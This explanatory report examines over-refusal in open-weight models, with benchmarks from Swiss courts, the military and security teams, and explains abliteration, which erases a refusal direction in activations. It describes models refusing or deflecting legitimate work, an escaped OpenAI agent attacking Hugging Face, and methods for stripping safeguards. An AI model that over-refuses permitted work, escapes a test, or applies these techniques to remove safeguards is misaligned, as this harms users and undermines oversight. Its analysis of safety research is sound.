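# Removing and rebuilding safety guardrails on an open-weight model: effects on tone, refusals and remaining safety

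## What refusal training does and why some users change it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that turn these models into assistants also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often add filters as a second barrier. A guardrail is any such limit on what a model will do, whether it is trained into the model or placed around it. An open-weight model is one that other people can download, run and alter because its trained parameters, called weights, are available to them. The tendency to refuse is part of those weights, so anyone who downloads them can weaken or remove it.

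Some users remove a model's guardrails to get help that no responsible developer would give. Others do so because the guardrails obstruct their lawful work, and a few organisations in this second group replace the guardrails with their own limits.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Developers train it to do both through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

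Fine-tuning usually starts with examples of good answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that this training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here x is a request, y_t is the t-th piece of the model's answer, and π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that piece, given the request and the earlier pieces. The formula has no term for safety, so the model learns to refuse from the training data. The developer mixes ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and polite refusals, and the model learns to imitate both. The same paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues, in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, yet the trained model responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

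Training a model to imitate examples of refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse in Hausa, a West African language. After training on one of their two sets of examples, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless requests and gave a helpful answer to only 18%. They then added preference training, which uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. Wrong refusals fell to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. The researchers conclude that a model learns how to refuse from examples and when to refuse from preferences.

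Preference pairs can also directly target over-refusal, which is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For harmless prompts, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) ranked a helpful answer above an over-refusal, because the instruction training that made its models harder to attack also made them refuse more harmless requests.

A third tool is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple scheme rewards the model for declining harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move away from that scheme to a score based on the answer instead of the request. More severe unsafe content lowers the score further, and help raises it, even when the help is indirect, such as a safe alternative. OpenAI reports that this made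 GPT-5 more helpful than its earlier model o3 and its remaining failures less severe, though OpenAI was assessing its own product.

Some over-refusal remains with all of these methods, probably in part because harmful training requests contain many words that are harmless elsewhere. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are alarming in a safety data set but routine in database code. A model that has learned to associate such words with refusal will decline some ordinary programming questions. Single words probably don't explain all of it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which security requests models would refuse. A predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only attack-related keywords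 and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. Refusal seems to depend on how similar a request is, overall, to harmful ones.

None of this training deletes what the model knows. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a post on a personal blog, describes refusal as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. "Thin" is a simplification, since the training method affects how the model computes a refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open-weight models and found that the methods produced distinct internal patterns. No method met all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

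### Limits in the weights and limits around them

Trained refusal is only one of several guardrails on a chatbot used through its developer's website. The developer also adds written instructions to every conversation (the system prompt), may filter requests and answers, and can watch accounts for signs of abuse. While testing models for *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) sometimes received blank replies from a hosted model. They attributed the blank replies to filters outside the model and counted them separately from refusals, because such filters are much easier to change than the model's core behaviour.

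Almost none of these safeguards come with a download. The developer's filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers. Whoever runs the weights writes the system prompt and decides whether to add a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers and blocks those that break a policy. The trained refusals do come with the download, but the downloader can alter them too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that developers of closed models control every point of access, while others can modify and share open weights without oversight.

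A user whose problem comes from a provider's external filters may only need to run a model in-house, without changing its weights. Many advocates of removing guardrails overlook this option.

### Four answers to one request

Suppose a court clerk asks a model to summarise, in one sentence, a passage from a judgment. In it, a man stabs his neighbour twice in the arm during a quarrel over a parking space. The clerk might get any of these invented replies:

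| Kind of reply | What the clerk reads |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't summarise a passage that describes violence." |
| Deflection | "The passage concerns a serious dispute between two neighbours." |
| Disclaimer | "Please note that this content is deeply disturbing. The defendant stabbed his neighbour twice in the arm during a quarrel over parking." |
| Faithful answer | "The defendant stabbed his neighbour twice in the arm during a quarrel over parking." |

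In a refusal, the model declines the task for safety or policy reasons. In a deflection, it doesn't openly refuse but avoids the question or answers only in generalities. A disclaimer is a warning or moral comment added to an answer that otherwise completes the task. The clerk's request is legitimate, so the refusal is also an over-refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues separate these cases from those where a model declines because it lacks the information.

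The refusal is annoying but obvious. The deflection could do more damage, because it looks like a summary but leaves out the stabbing. The disclaimer leaves the facts intact but adds an unrequested opinion. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* that court staff can take such a warning as an attempt to influence how they judge the case. The researchers gave three open-weight models the same passage from a published Swiss ruling. Llama 3.3 refused, Gemma 4 did the task but added a content warning, and Qwen3 did it without comment. Counting only refusals would rate the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 replies as equally good.

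### Who wants the change

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own machines to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and Wuhrmann and colleagues report that this material routinely sets off refusals and warnings. Their narrow argument for removing the guardrails is that the court already holds the documents and its staff know the languages well enough to check the output. They concede that a model in ordinary use outside criminal law should be expected to refuse such passages or add a disclaimer. One author works at the court, and the two lead authors work for the company Surelio.ai.

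The military argument is much broader. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, so a model must never refuse a soldier's legitimate query. On a test written by army veterans, with questions chosen because models were likely to refuse them, the highest refusal rate was 98.2%. The authors all work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their argument also depends heavily on the query being legitimate, and a model that never refuses has no way to tell whether it is.

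Security defenders have the best-documented complaint about refusals. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, examined 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes vague answers and referrals to a professional. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. The one open-weight model in the study refused least, at 6.6%.

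Defenders' favourite example is an attack from July 2026, described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems, which host open models for the public. Staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the episode to argue that security teams need either a fallback for when their model refuses or a model that does not refuse at all. Bianco writes for Talos, the threat-research group of Cisco, which sells security products.

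The episode supports a narrower conclusion, that it is useful to have a capable model in-house. Hugging Face does not describe GLM-5.2 as altered, and it states that its experience is no argument against safety measures on hosted models. Bianco also reports that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had removed its guardrails. If so, the incident is also a warning about removing them.

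Some firms object instead to limits on political topics. The AI search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and released the result in 2025 as *R1 1776*, with the stated aim of removing Chinese Communist Party censorship. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price. Perplexity calls the altered model "unbiased", but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it offers the model on its own platform. More recently, Boswell (2026), in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, reported for CBS News that Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb and Uber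 use, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Reducing refusals would not be enough to fix this, because a model can answer readily and still leave out the facts.

Another argument for removing refusals is based on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration, which edits a model so that it can no longer use the internal signal that drives refusal. He told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, May 2026).

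### The case against

The edit that lets a clerk summarise a stabbing also works for people who intend harm. NPR reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a named building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI help with scam calls. These are anecdotes, and the first is an unverified boast. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, worries less about the information these models give than about the encouragement. Some altered models respond to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worries that this could push an isolated person further.

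Removing a model's guardrails no longer takes much skill. Noam Schwartz, who heads Alice, an AI security company that sells safety services, told NPR that work once reserved for senior specialists can now be done on a cheap laptop. *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. In January 2026, Vicens reported for Reuters in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers had found guardrails missing from hundreds of running copies of open models.

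The original developer cannot see this use or undo it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said in 2024 that a developer who publishes weights cannot moderate what users do with them or take them back, and that deleting them from a hosting site does not remove copies people already have. Closed models are misused too, but their developers can detect and stop some of it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, opens with the misuse of a closed model, Anthropic's Claude, in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes how the company found and disrupted malicious operations on its service over eight months. A developer cannot do the same for a model running on a stranger's laptop. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison,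 but NTIA has no such stake and reached the same view of released weights.

How much this counts against a particular court or security team depends on where the altered model goes. Bianco points out that attackers mostly don't need to strip a model, since they can pick one that seldom refuses. If that is right, criminals gain very little from one more altered model behind a court's access controls. Wuhrmann and colleagues rely on this kind of containment, and released neither the altered weights nor the prompts they used to make them. Publishing an altered model, as Perplexity did, makes it permanently available to everyone. Containment does not remove the risk from insiders, though, and Wuhrmann and colleagues found that their edit sharply increased the model's compliance with harmful requests unrelated to court work.

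Bianco's point also weakens the defenders' case. If permissive models are so easy to find, a blocked security team can use one too instead of altering a model.

### The order of the work

An organisation whose work is really obstructed by a model's guardrails should therefore first test the model on the kinds of requests it makes, in the languages it uses, and count deflections and disclaimers as well as refusals. It can then try smaller remedies, such as a different system prompt or a different model. There is a case for changing the weights only if those fail.

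After changing the weights, the organisation has to find out how much refusal remains, whether the model's tone and judgement have shifted, whether it has become less accurate, and how much spillover there is, meaning new compliance with harmful requests outside the purpose of the change. It then rebuilds safety through new training, guardrails around the model, or both. Published studies mostly cover one of these stages, and very few follow a single model through both removal and rebuilding, so good results at one stage are weak evidence about the finished system. That system needs its own tests before anyone decides who may use it and whether to share the weights outside the organisation.

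## Measuring over-refusal and trying smaller changes first

An organisation that suspects over-refusal needs to test its model on the hardest material it handles, to see how the model fails, and on a random sample of ordinary work, to see how often it fails. Researchers have published one hard test set for courts and another for the military. Neither gives a failure rate for daily use, but together they show what a good test has to measure.

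### A test built from court rulings

Wuhrmann and colleagues built TF-RefusalBench from the published rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (in French, the Tribunal fédéral, or TF). They collected over 15,000 criminal-law documents and kept paragraphs of more than 1,000 characters that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. That left 648 extracts. The researchers used three language models to compare the extracts in pairs by the severity of the harm described, and kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89% concern sexual content or minors, and the rest physical violence.

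The researchers selected passages by severity because it is a property of the passage. If they had selected passages that models refuse, the results would have depended on which models they used for the selection.

The 100 extracts were originally in German or French. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of them, so the researchers used Grok-4.3, a model with weak safeguards, to produce the missing versions in German, French, Italian and English. Each of the 400 resulting passages appears in 13 prompts, for a total of 5,200. Six of the 13 ask for a translation into one of the three other languages, with the instruction in either the source or the target language. The other seven ask for a summary, which can also be in the original language. Each model answered every prompt three times.

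Three judge models then labelled each answer for refusals and disclaimers, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on refusals was about 0.98, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Their agreement on disclaimers was 0.75 to 0.80, so the disclaimer rates are more approximate.

| Model | Refused summaries (%) | Refused translations (%) | Summaries with disclaimer (%) | Translations with disclaimer (%) |
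|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 |

Gemma 4 almost never refuses but adds a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, while GPT-OSS refuses most often and never adds a disclaimer.

The researchers also tried to count answers that complete the task but omit or soften explicit details, but they dropped this measure from the main results because their judges could not agree on which answers did this. One judge flagged 12.3% of Llama's summaries, more than Llama refused, and a manual check confirmed that Llama sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence. A clerk who hasn't read the original cannot notice such an omission, so an organisation that cares about faithful summaries needs people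 to compare a sample of them with the source.

Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as failure rates in everyday use. Refusals and disclaimers became rare beyond roughly the 100 most severe extracts, and all 648 extracts came from a small part of the court's output. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*, the court hears between 7,000 and 8,000 appeals a year and introduced ChatTF, its internal alternative to commercial chatbots, in 2025. The researchers give no failure rate for ordinary requests, but the court could estimate one from a small random sample. If none of 300 sampled requests fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.

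### Why language and repetition matter

How often a model refuses or adds disclaimers depends strongly on the language it writes in. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German. Apertus added disclaimers to 20.4% of its translations into English and 2.3% of those into Italian. No language was the worst for every model, which Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute to uneven safety training. Three of the four versions of each passage are machine translations, so differences in wording could explain some of the variation. Still, a test in English alone would have missed most of Llama's refusals.

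The language of the instruction also affects refusals, and this comparison is cleaner because the passage stays the same. If a clerk wants a German passage translated into French, asking in German instead of French multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Writing the instruction in the target language takes no extra work, so it is worth trying first.

Chance also plays a large part. Let Y be 1 if an answer contains a refusal or disclaimer and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be the probability of a 1 for a particular prompt and model. The total variation then splits into two parts:

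$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

Some of the variation in whether a response contains a refusal or disclaimer comes from stable differences between prompts and models. The rest comes from randomness in how a model samples words, which Wuhrmann and colleagues put at 27% of the total. Across the five models, 81.1% of prompt-and-model pairs never produced a refusal or disclaimer in three runs, 8.2% did so once, 4.7% twice and 6.0% every time. About two thirds of the pairs that ever produced one therefore also gave at least one response without one. The 27% is probably too low, because it treats each three-run average as the true probability. The standard correction for so few runs raises it to about 41%.

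Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar instability with 876 harmful prompts and four smaller models. Larsen varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness a model uses, and the random seed, the number that starts the random process. Depending on the model, responses to 18–28% of prompts switched between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, 5–12% switched, partly because the judge model was inconsistent. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when a test mixes temperatures. The study did not cover legitimate requests, but responses varied most for borderline prompts, which are likely to include legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

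### The military benchmark

US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the 221 questions in MIL-DEFLECT-GOLD-ALPHA without AI help. FitzGerald and colleagues asked them for questions that were realistic, common and likely to trigger refusals. The researchers sorted each reply into one of five categories: answered, deflected, refused, lacking information or blank. Weakening refusals would not help a model that lacks information, and might lead it to make something up.

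The results for 31 public models vary enormously. These six cover the range:

| Model | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) | Refused (%) | Lacked information (%) | Blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 0.6 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5 | 6.8 | 64.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 69.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
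| GPT 5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The deflection figures are probably too low. A program first searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model sorted only the replies that contained one, so a vague reply without such a phrase counted as a real answer. FitzGerald and colleagues searched for phrases first because, when they used the judge alone, violent content often triggered its own safety training and it marked full answers as refusals. Three different judges agreed on at least 98.6% of cases, but they could make the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet checked them against human labels.

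Phrase-matching alone can overcount refusals. Campbell and colleagues used it in their study of security students, then had three people label 200 of the replies. Phrase-matching counted 50% of those replies as refusals, while the people counted only 35%, so the study's reported overall refusal rate of 12.2% is probably too high. Whichever method an organisation uses, its own staff should label a sample of the replies by hand.

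Writing realistic questions takes experts' time, so FitzGerald and colleagues also had models generate two larger sets. One contained 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, and the public models ranked in much the same order on these as on the originals, with correlations above 0.9. The other contained 1,047 questions that a model wrote from a list of topics, and it was less reliable. Command R+ answered 56.7% of these but only 17.5% of the veterans' questions, while one version of Grok 4.1 Fast answered 13.9% of these and 58.1% of the veterans'. Some of the topic-based questions asked about things that don't exist or left out essential details. Real requests, or close variations on them, are a more reliable basis for a test.

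### Trained refusal or a filter?

FitzGerald and colleagues attribute blank replies to filters outside the model, but a blank reply doesn't prove a filter was involved. One of their own models, which they ran themselves, left 1% of one synthetic set blank. A filter could also return a polite message that looks like a trained refusal. You can check an open-weight model by running the same weights on a machine with no filters and repeating the requests. Refusals that persist come from the model, or from a system prompt if there is one. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, ran all their models on their own hardware for this reason.

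### Trying another model

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) divides remedies for over-refusal into those that train the model further and those that act while it is running, such as a new prompt. Switching to a different model, which fits neither group, may be the simplest remedy. Three of the five models in the court test refused at most 0.2% of requests, and Wuhrmann and colleagues describe refusal on their test set as "largely solved".

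Choosing a more permissive starting model may achieve most of the reduction in refusals that abliteration does. FitzGerald and colleagues' company built EdgeRunner 20B on gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner Medium on Mistral Small 3.2. EdgeRunner 20B answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, while EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7%. An abliterated version of EdgeRunner 20B answered 69.5%. The company may have trained the two products differently, so the starting model may not account for the whole difference between them.

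A model that suits one field can fail in another. Qwen3 32B refused nothing in the court test but refused 64.6% of the veterans' questions. Settings also matter. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of those questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it on. An organisation therefore has reason to try several models and settings on its own requests.

A low refusal rate doesn't make a model good at the job, either. Wuhrmann and colleagues did not compare the five models on quality because their judges agreed too little about small differences. Qwen3's perfect record is therefore no evidence that it translates Swiss legal German well. Switching to a new model also means accepting its developer's other choices, such as Qwen's omission of the violence in Hong Kong.

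Confidentiality narrows the choice further. Brunner (2026) explains in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* that ChatTF anonymises prompts before sending them to commercial models such as ChatGPT, but not when it uses Llama 3.3 or Apertus. Brunner, who heads the court's IT and co-wrote the benchmark paper, also argues that models carry their creators' values and that Switzerland should build its own. That could be a reason to avoid Qwen, though it also applies to Llama, which is American.

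The court may already have most of what it needs in Apertus, a Swiss model that ChatTF offers. The 70B version refused almost nothing in the benchmark, and it added disclaimers mostly when translating into English. When it translated into German, French and Italian, the languages in which the court publishes its rulings, it added them to between 2.3% and 5.7% of outputs, even on this very hard material. If its translations are good enough, clerks could use it for the passages that Llama refuses.

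### Trying a different prompt

Wuhrmann and colleagues tested system prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, using 250 benchmark prompts that had produced refusals or disclaimers and 250 that had not. They compared an empty system prompt with four others. One described a generic helpful assistant. A short one identified the model in a single sentence as an assistant at the court. A detailed one added the task and asked for precise, neutral and faithful work. The longest also explained that disturbing material was a legitimate part of the court's work, and told the model to reproduce it without refusing, softening or adding warnings.

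The single sentence halved the refusal rate and also reduced disclaimers. Explicit permission mainly reduced disclaimers and reduced refusals only moderately. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request. Oddly, permission to reproduce violent content reduced refusals less than a job title alone, possibly because mentioning explicit material and not refusing resembles the language people use to trick models, but the experiment did not test this.

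The researchers ran each system prompt only once and say that a larger analysis is needed. Anyone who repeats the experiment should also run the empty system prompt again, because some of the 250 problem prompts had failed partly by chance and would fail less often on a second try with any system prompt.

Kucherenko and colleagues found the opposite effect in smaller models. They put the sentence "I am legal counsel working for a national supreme court" before each request and tested four models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. On 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, the added sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus 8B's refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French, but by less than three percentage points in English and German. The small Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models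 refused at most 0.5% of requests with or without the sentence.

The two studies share an author, Andrei Kucharavy, but differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Wuhrmann and colleagues used a much larger model and stated its role in the system prompt. Kucherenko and colleagues stated the user's role at the start of the request and asked for key information instead of a translation or summary. Campbell and colleagues' results fit the second study, since refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when they reworded security requests to remove claims of authorisation. Stating the model's role may therefore reduce refusals even if stating the user's role increases them. No study has compared the two directly, so an organisation should test both.

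Prompts can weaken safety too, although a bad prompt is easy to withdraw. *Beyond Over-Refusal (2025)* tested three remedies that don't change the model's weights: telling the model to ignore a trigger word, rephrasing the request automatically, and reducing the influence of trigger words as the model runs. All three made models more willing to answer both safe and unsafe prompts. An organisation should therefore include clearly harmful requests when it tests a new prompt.

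### When altering the weights is still worth considering

Changing the weights becomes a reasonable option when all of these conditions hold:

- The model fails often enough on a random sample of ordinary work to cause real cost or delay. The organisation should decide what rate it can accept before it measures, because almost any remaining refusals can look like a reason to act afterwards.
- The same weights still fail on a machine without filters, on requests where the model has the information it needs.
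- Every other model the organisation could run does the job worse or is unacceptable for a reason it can state, such as confidentiality.
- The best prompt it can find still leaves too many failures, over repeated runs and in each language that staff use.

The military case only partly meets these conditions. Even the best public model left a third of the veterans' questions unanswered, so switching models may not be enough. But the veterans chose questions that models were unlikely to answer, and FitzGerald and colleagues go straight from measuring refusals to abliteration without reporting that they tried system prompts.

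The court's case for altering Llama is weaker on the published evidence. Wuhrmann and colleagues present their remedies as help for an institution "locked into a deployed model", but ChatTF offers more than one model. The court would first need to show that refusals disrupt ordinary work, that Apertus translates or summarises too poorly to handle the refused passages, and that a one-sentence system prompt doesn't solve enough of the problem.

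## How refusal is removed from a model's weights

An organisation that still has good reason to change a model's weights can erase the internal signal that drives refusal (abliteration), fine-tune the model on answers to the kinds of request it used to refuse, or fine-tune it for the organisation's own legitimate task without targeting refusal. These methods change different amounts of the model, which affects the likely side effects and how easily the organisation can undo the change.

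### The refusal direction

A language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each layer updates the list in turn, and the model uses the final version to predict the next piece. The list is a vector, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in this space. The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

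Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

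Each μ is an average activation vector. Dividing the difference d by its length gives r, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

A difference between two averages could accompany refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested whether changing the direction changed the models' behavior. When they erased it, the models answered many harmful requests that they had previously refused, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusal in these models.

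It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself. If so, erasing it could also weaken the model's ability to recognise danger.

### Erasing the direction

To erase the refusal direction, you subtract from each activation vector h the part that lies along r:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

This operation is a projection. The dot product h·r measures how far h extends in the refusal direction, and multiplying r by it gives the part of h to remove. The new vector h' has no component along r, and the part of h at right angles to r is unchanged.

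The formula does not depend on the subject of the request or who is asking, which is a basic reason to expect spillover from abliteration.

An operator can apply the projection while the model runs and switch it off afterwards, or make it permanent by editing the weights. Each layer adds its output to the activation vector, so if the edit stops every layer from adding anything along r, the vector has no component along r. Arditi and colleagues show that the temporary and permanent versions are mathematically equivalent, so an organisation can study the effects before it creates an altered copy of the model.

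The equivalence can fail in some newer designs. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the Gemma and OLMo models in that study rescale a layer's output after the edited weights produce it. This can restore part of the erased direction.

### A toy example of overlap

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Refusal lies along r = (1, 0). A general "caution" feature, which leads the model to mention risks and doubts, lies along c = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their overlap is r·c = 0.6.

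Now take an activation that contains a caution signal of strength 1 and nothing else, so that h = (0.6, 0.8). The projection gives:

$$h' = (0.6,\ 0.8) - 0.6\,(1,\ 0) = (0,\ 0.8)$$

$$h' \cdot c = 0 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

The edit targeted only refusal, but it also reduced the caution signal from 1 to 0.64. In general, a feature whose overlap with refusal is s keeps 1 − s² of its strength.

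The drop is larger when the request also triggers refusal. Adding a refusal signal of strength 1 gives h = (1.6, 0.8), and the projection lowers its value on the caution scale from 1.6 to 0.64. If overlap causes side effects in real models, they should be strongest on subjects close to those the model refuses. One result from Arditi and colleagues fits this prediction. Their edited models lost accuracy most consistently on a test of popular falsehoods that includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

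The toy example shows how overlap could cause side effects but does not prove that it does. The overlap of 0.6 is invented, and researchers have to measure the actual overlap in a real model.

The overlaps researchers have measured are mostly smaller. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that the refusal direction's overlap with a compliant-persona direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Random directions gave overlaps below 0.045 in size. By the rule above, projection would leave about 97% of the persona signal in the Llama model and 92% in the Qwen model. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports overlaps of about 0.2 with logic and coding features in one small model.

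A small overlap between two directions does not guarantee that erasing one will have little effect on the other, because later layers transform the activations in complicated ways. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) erased a direction exactly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, and the usual direction still became weaker in later layers.

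The same study has the best evidence that imprecise removal does damage. The researchers trained a refusal direction so that removing it would change answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing this direction reduced accuracy on the test of popular falsehoods by about 40% less than removing the simple difference of averages did. Some of the accuracy lost with the simple direction therefore seems to come from removing other information mixed into it.

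### More than one direction

Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found "cones" of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone contains all the directions you can make by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts, and here each mixture influenced refusal. Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 uses 5,120 numbers per piece of text, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

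*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one dominant direction that governs refusal in Llama 3 8B, and smaller directions that correspond to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete questions and to requests beyond a model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, with typical overlaps of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse more in much the same way, including on harmless requests. The directions mainly changed the wording of the refusals. Some produced moral judgements, while others produced expressions of confusion or reminders that the model is not human. The researchers attribute this to a core of internal features that all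 kinds of refusal share, plus specialised features for particular styles and subjects.

Erasing a direction was more selective than adding one. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. An organisation would usually want to keep those refusals, because the model may otherwise make up an answer.

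Recognising harm also seems to be partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which models still internally represented a request as harmful when a trick prompt had suppressed the refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured an overlap of only 0.16 between the two signals in GPT-OSS. In that study, refusal depended specifically on harm in two of the four models, on broader moral content in another, and on something unclear in the fourth. An abliterated model may therefore still detect harm without acting on it, but an organisation cannot assume that it will.

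Refusal also has no single location in the weights. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that 28–48% of the relevant components were enough to reproduce at least 88% of the refusal direction's effect in four models. In two of the models, the remaining components also carried a weaker version of the signal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), two methods each selected the 1% of weights that seemed most important for refusal. The selections overlapped by only 3–6%, yet changing either set could make a model refuse.

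Removing refusal may not always require many directions. Young cites work by Wang and colleagues in which a single direction was enough to control safety refusals, and describes the evidence as mixed. A model can represent refusal in several dimensions while one of them has most of the influence.

### Why refusal can be so concentrated

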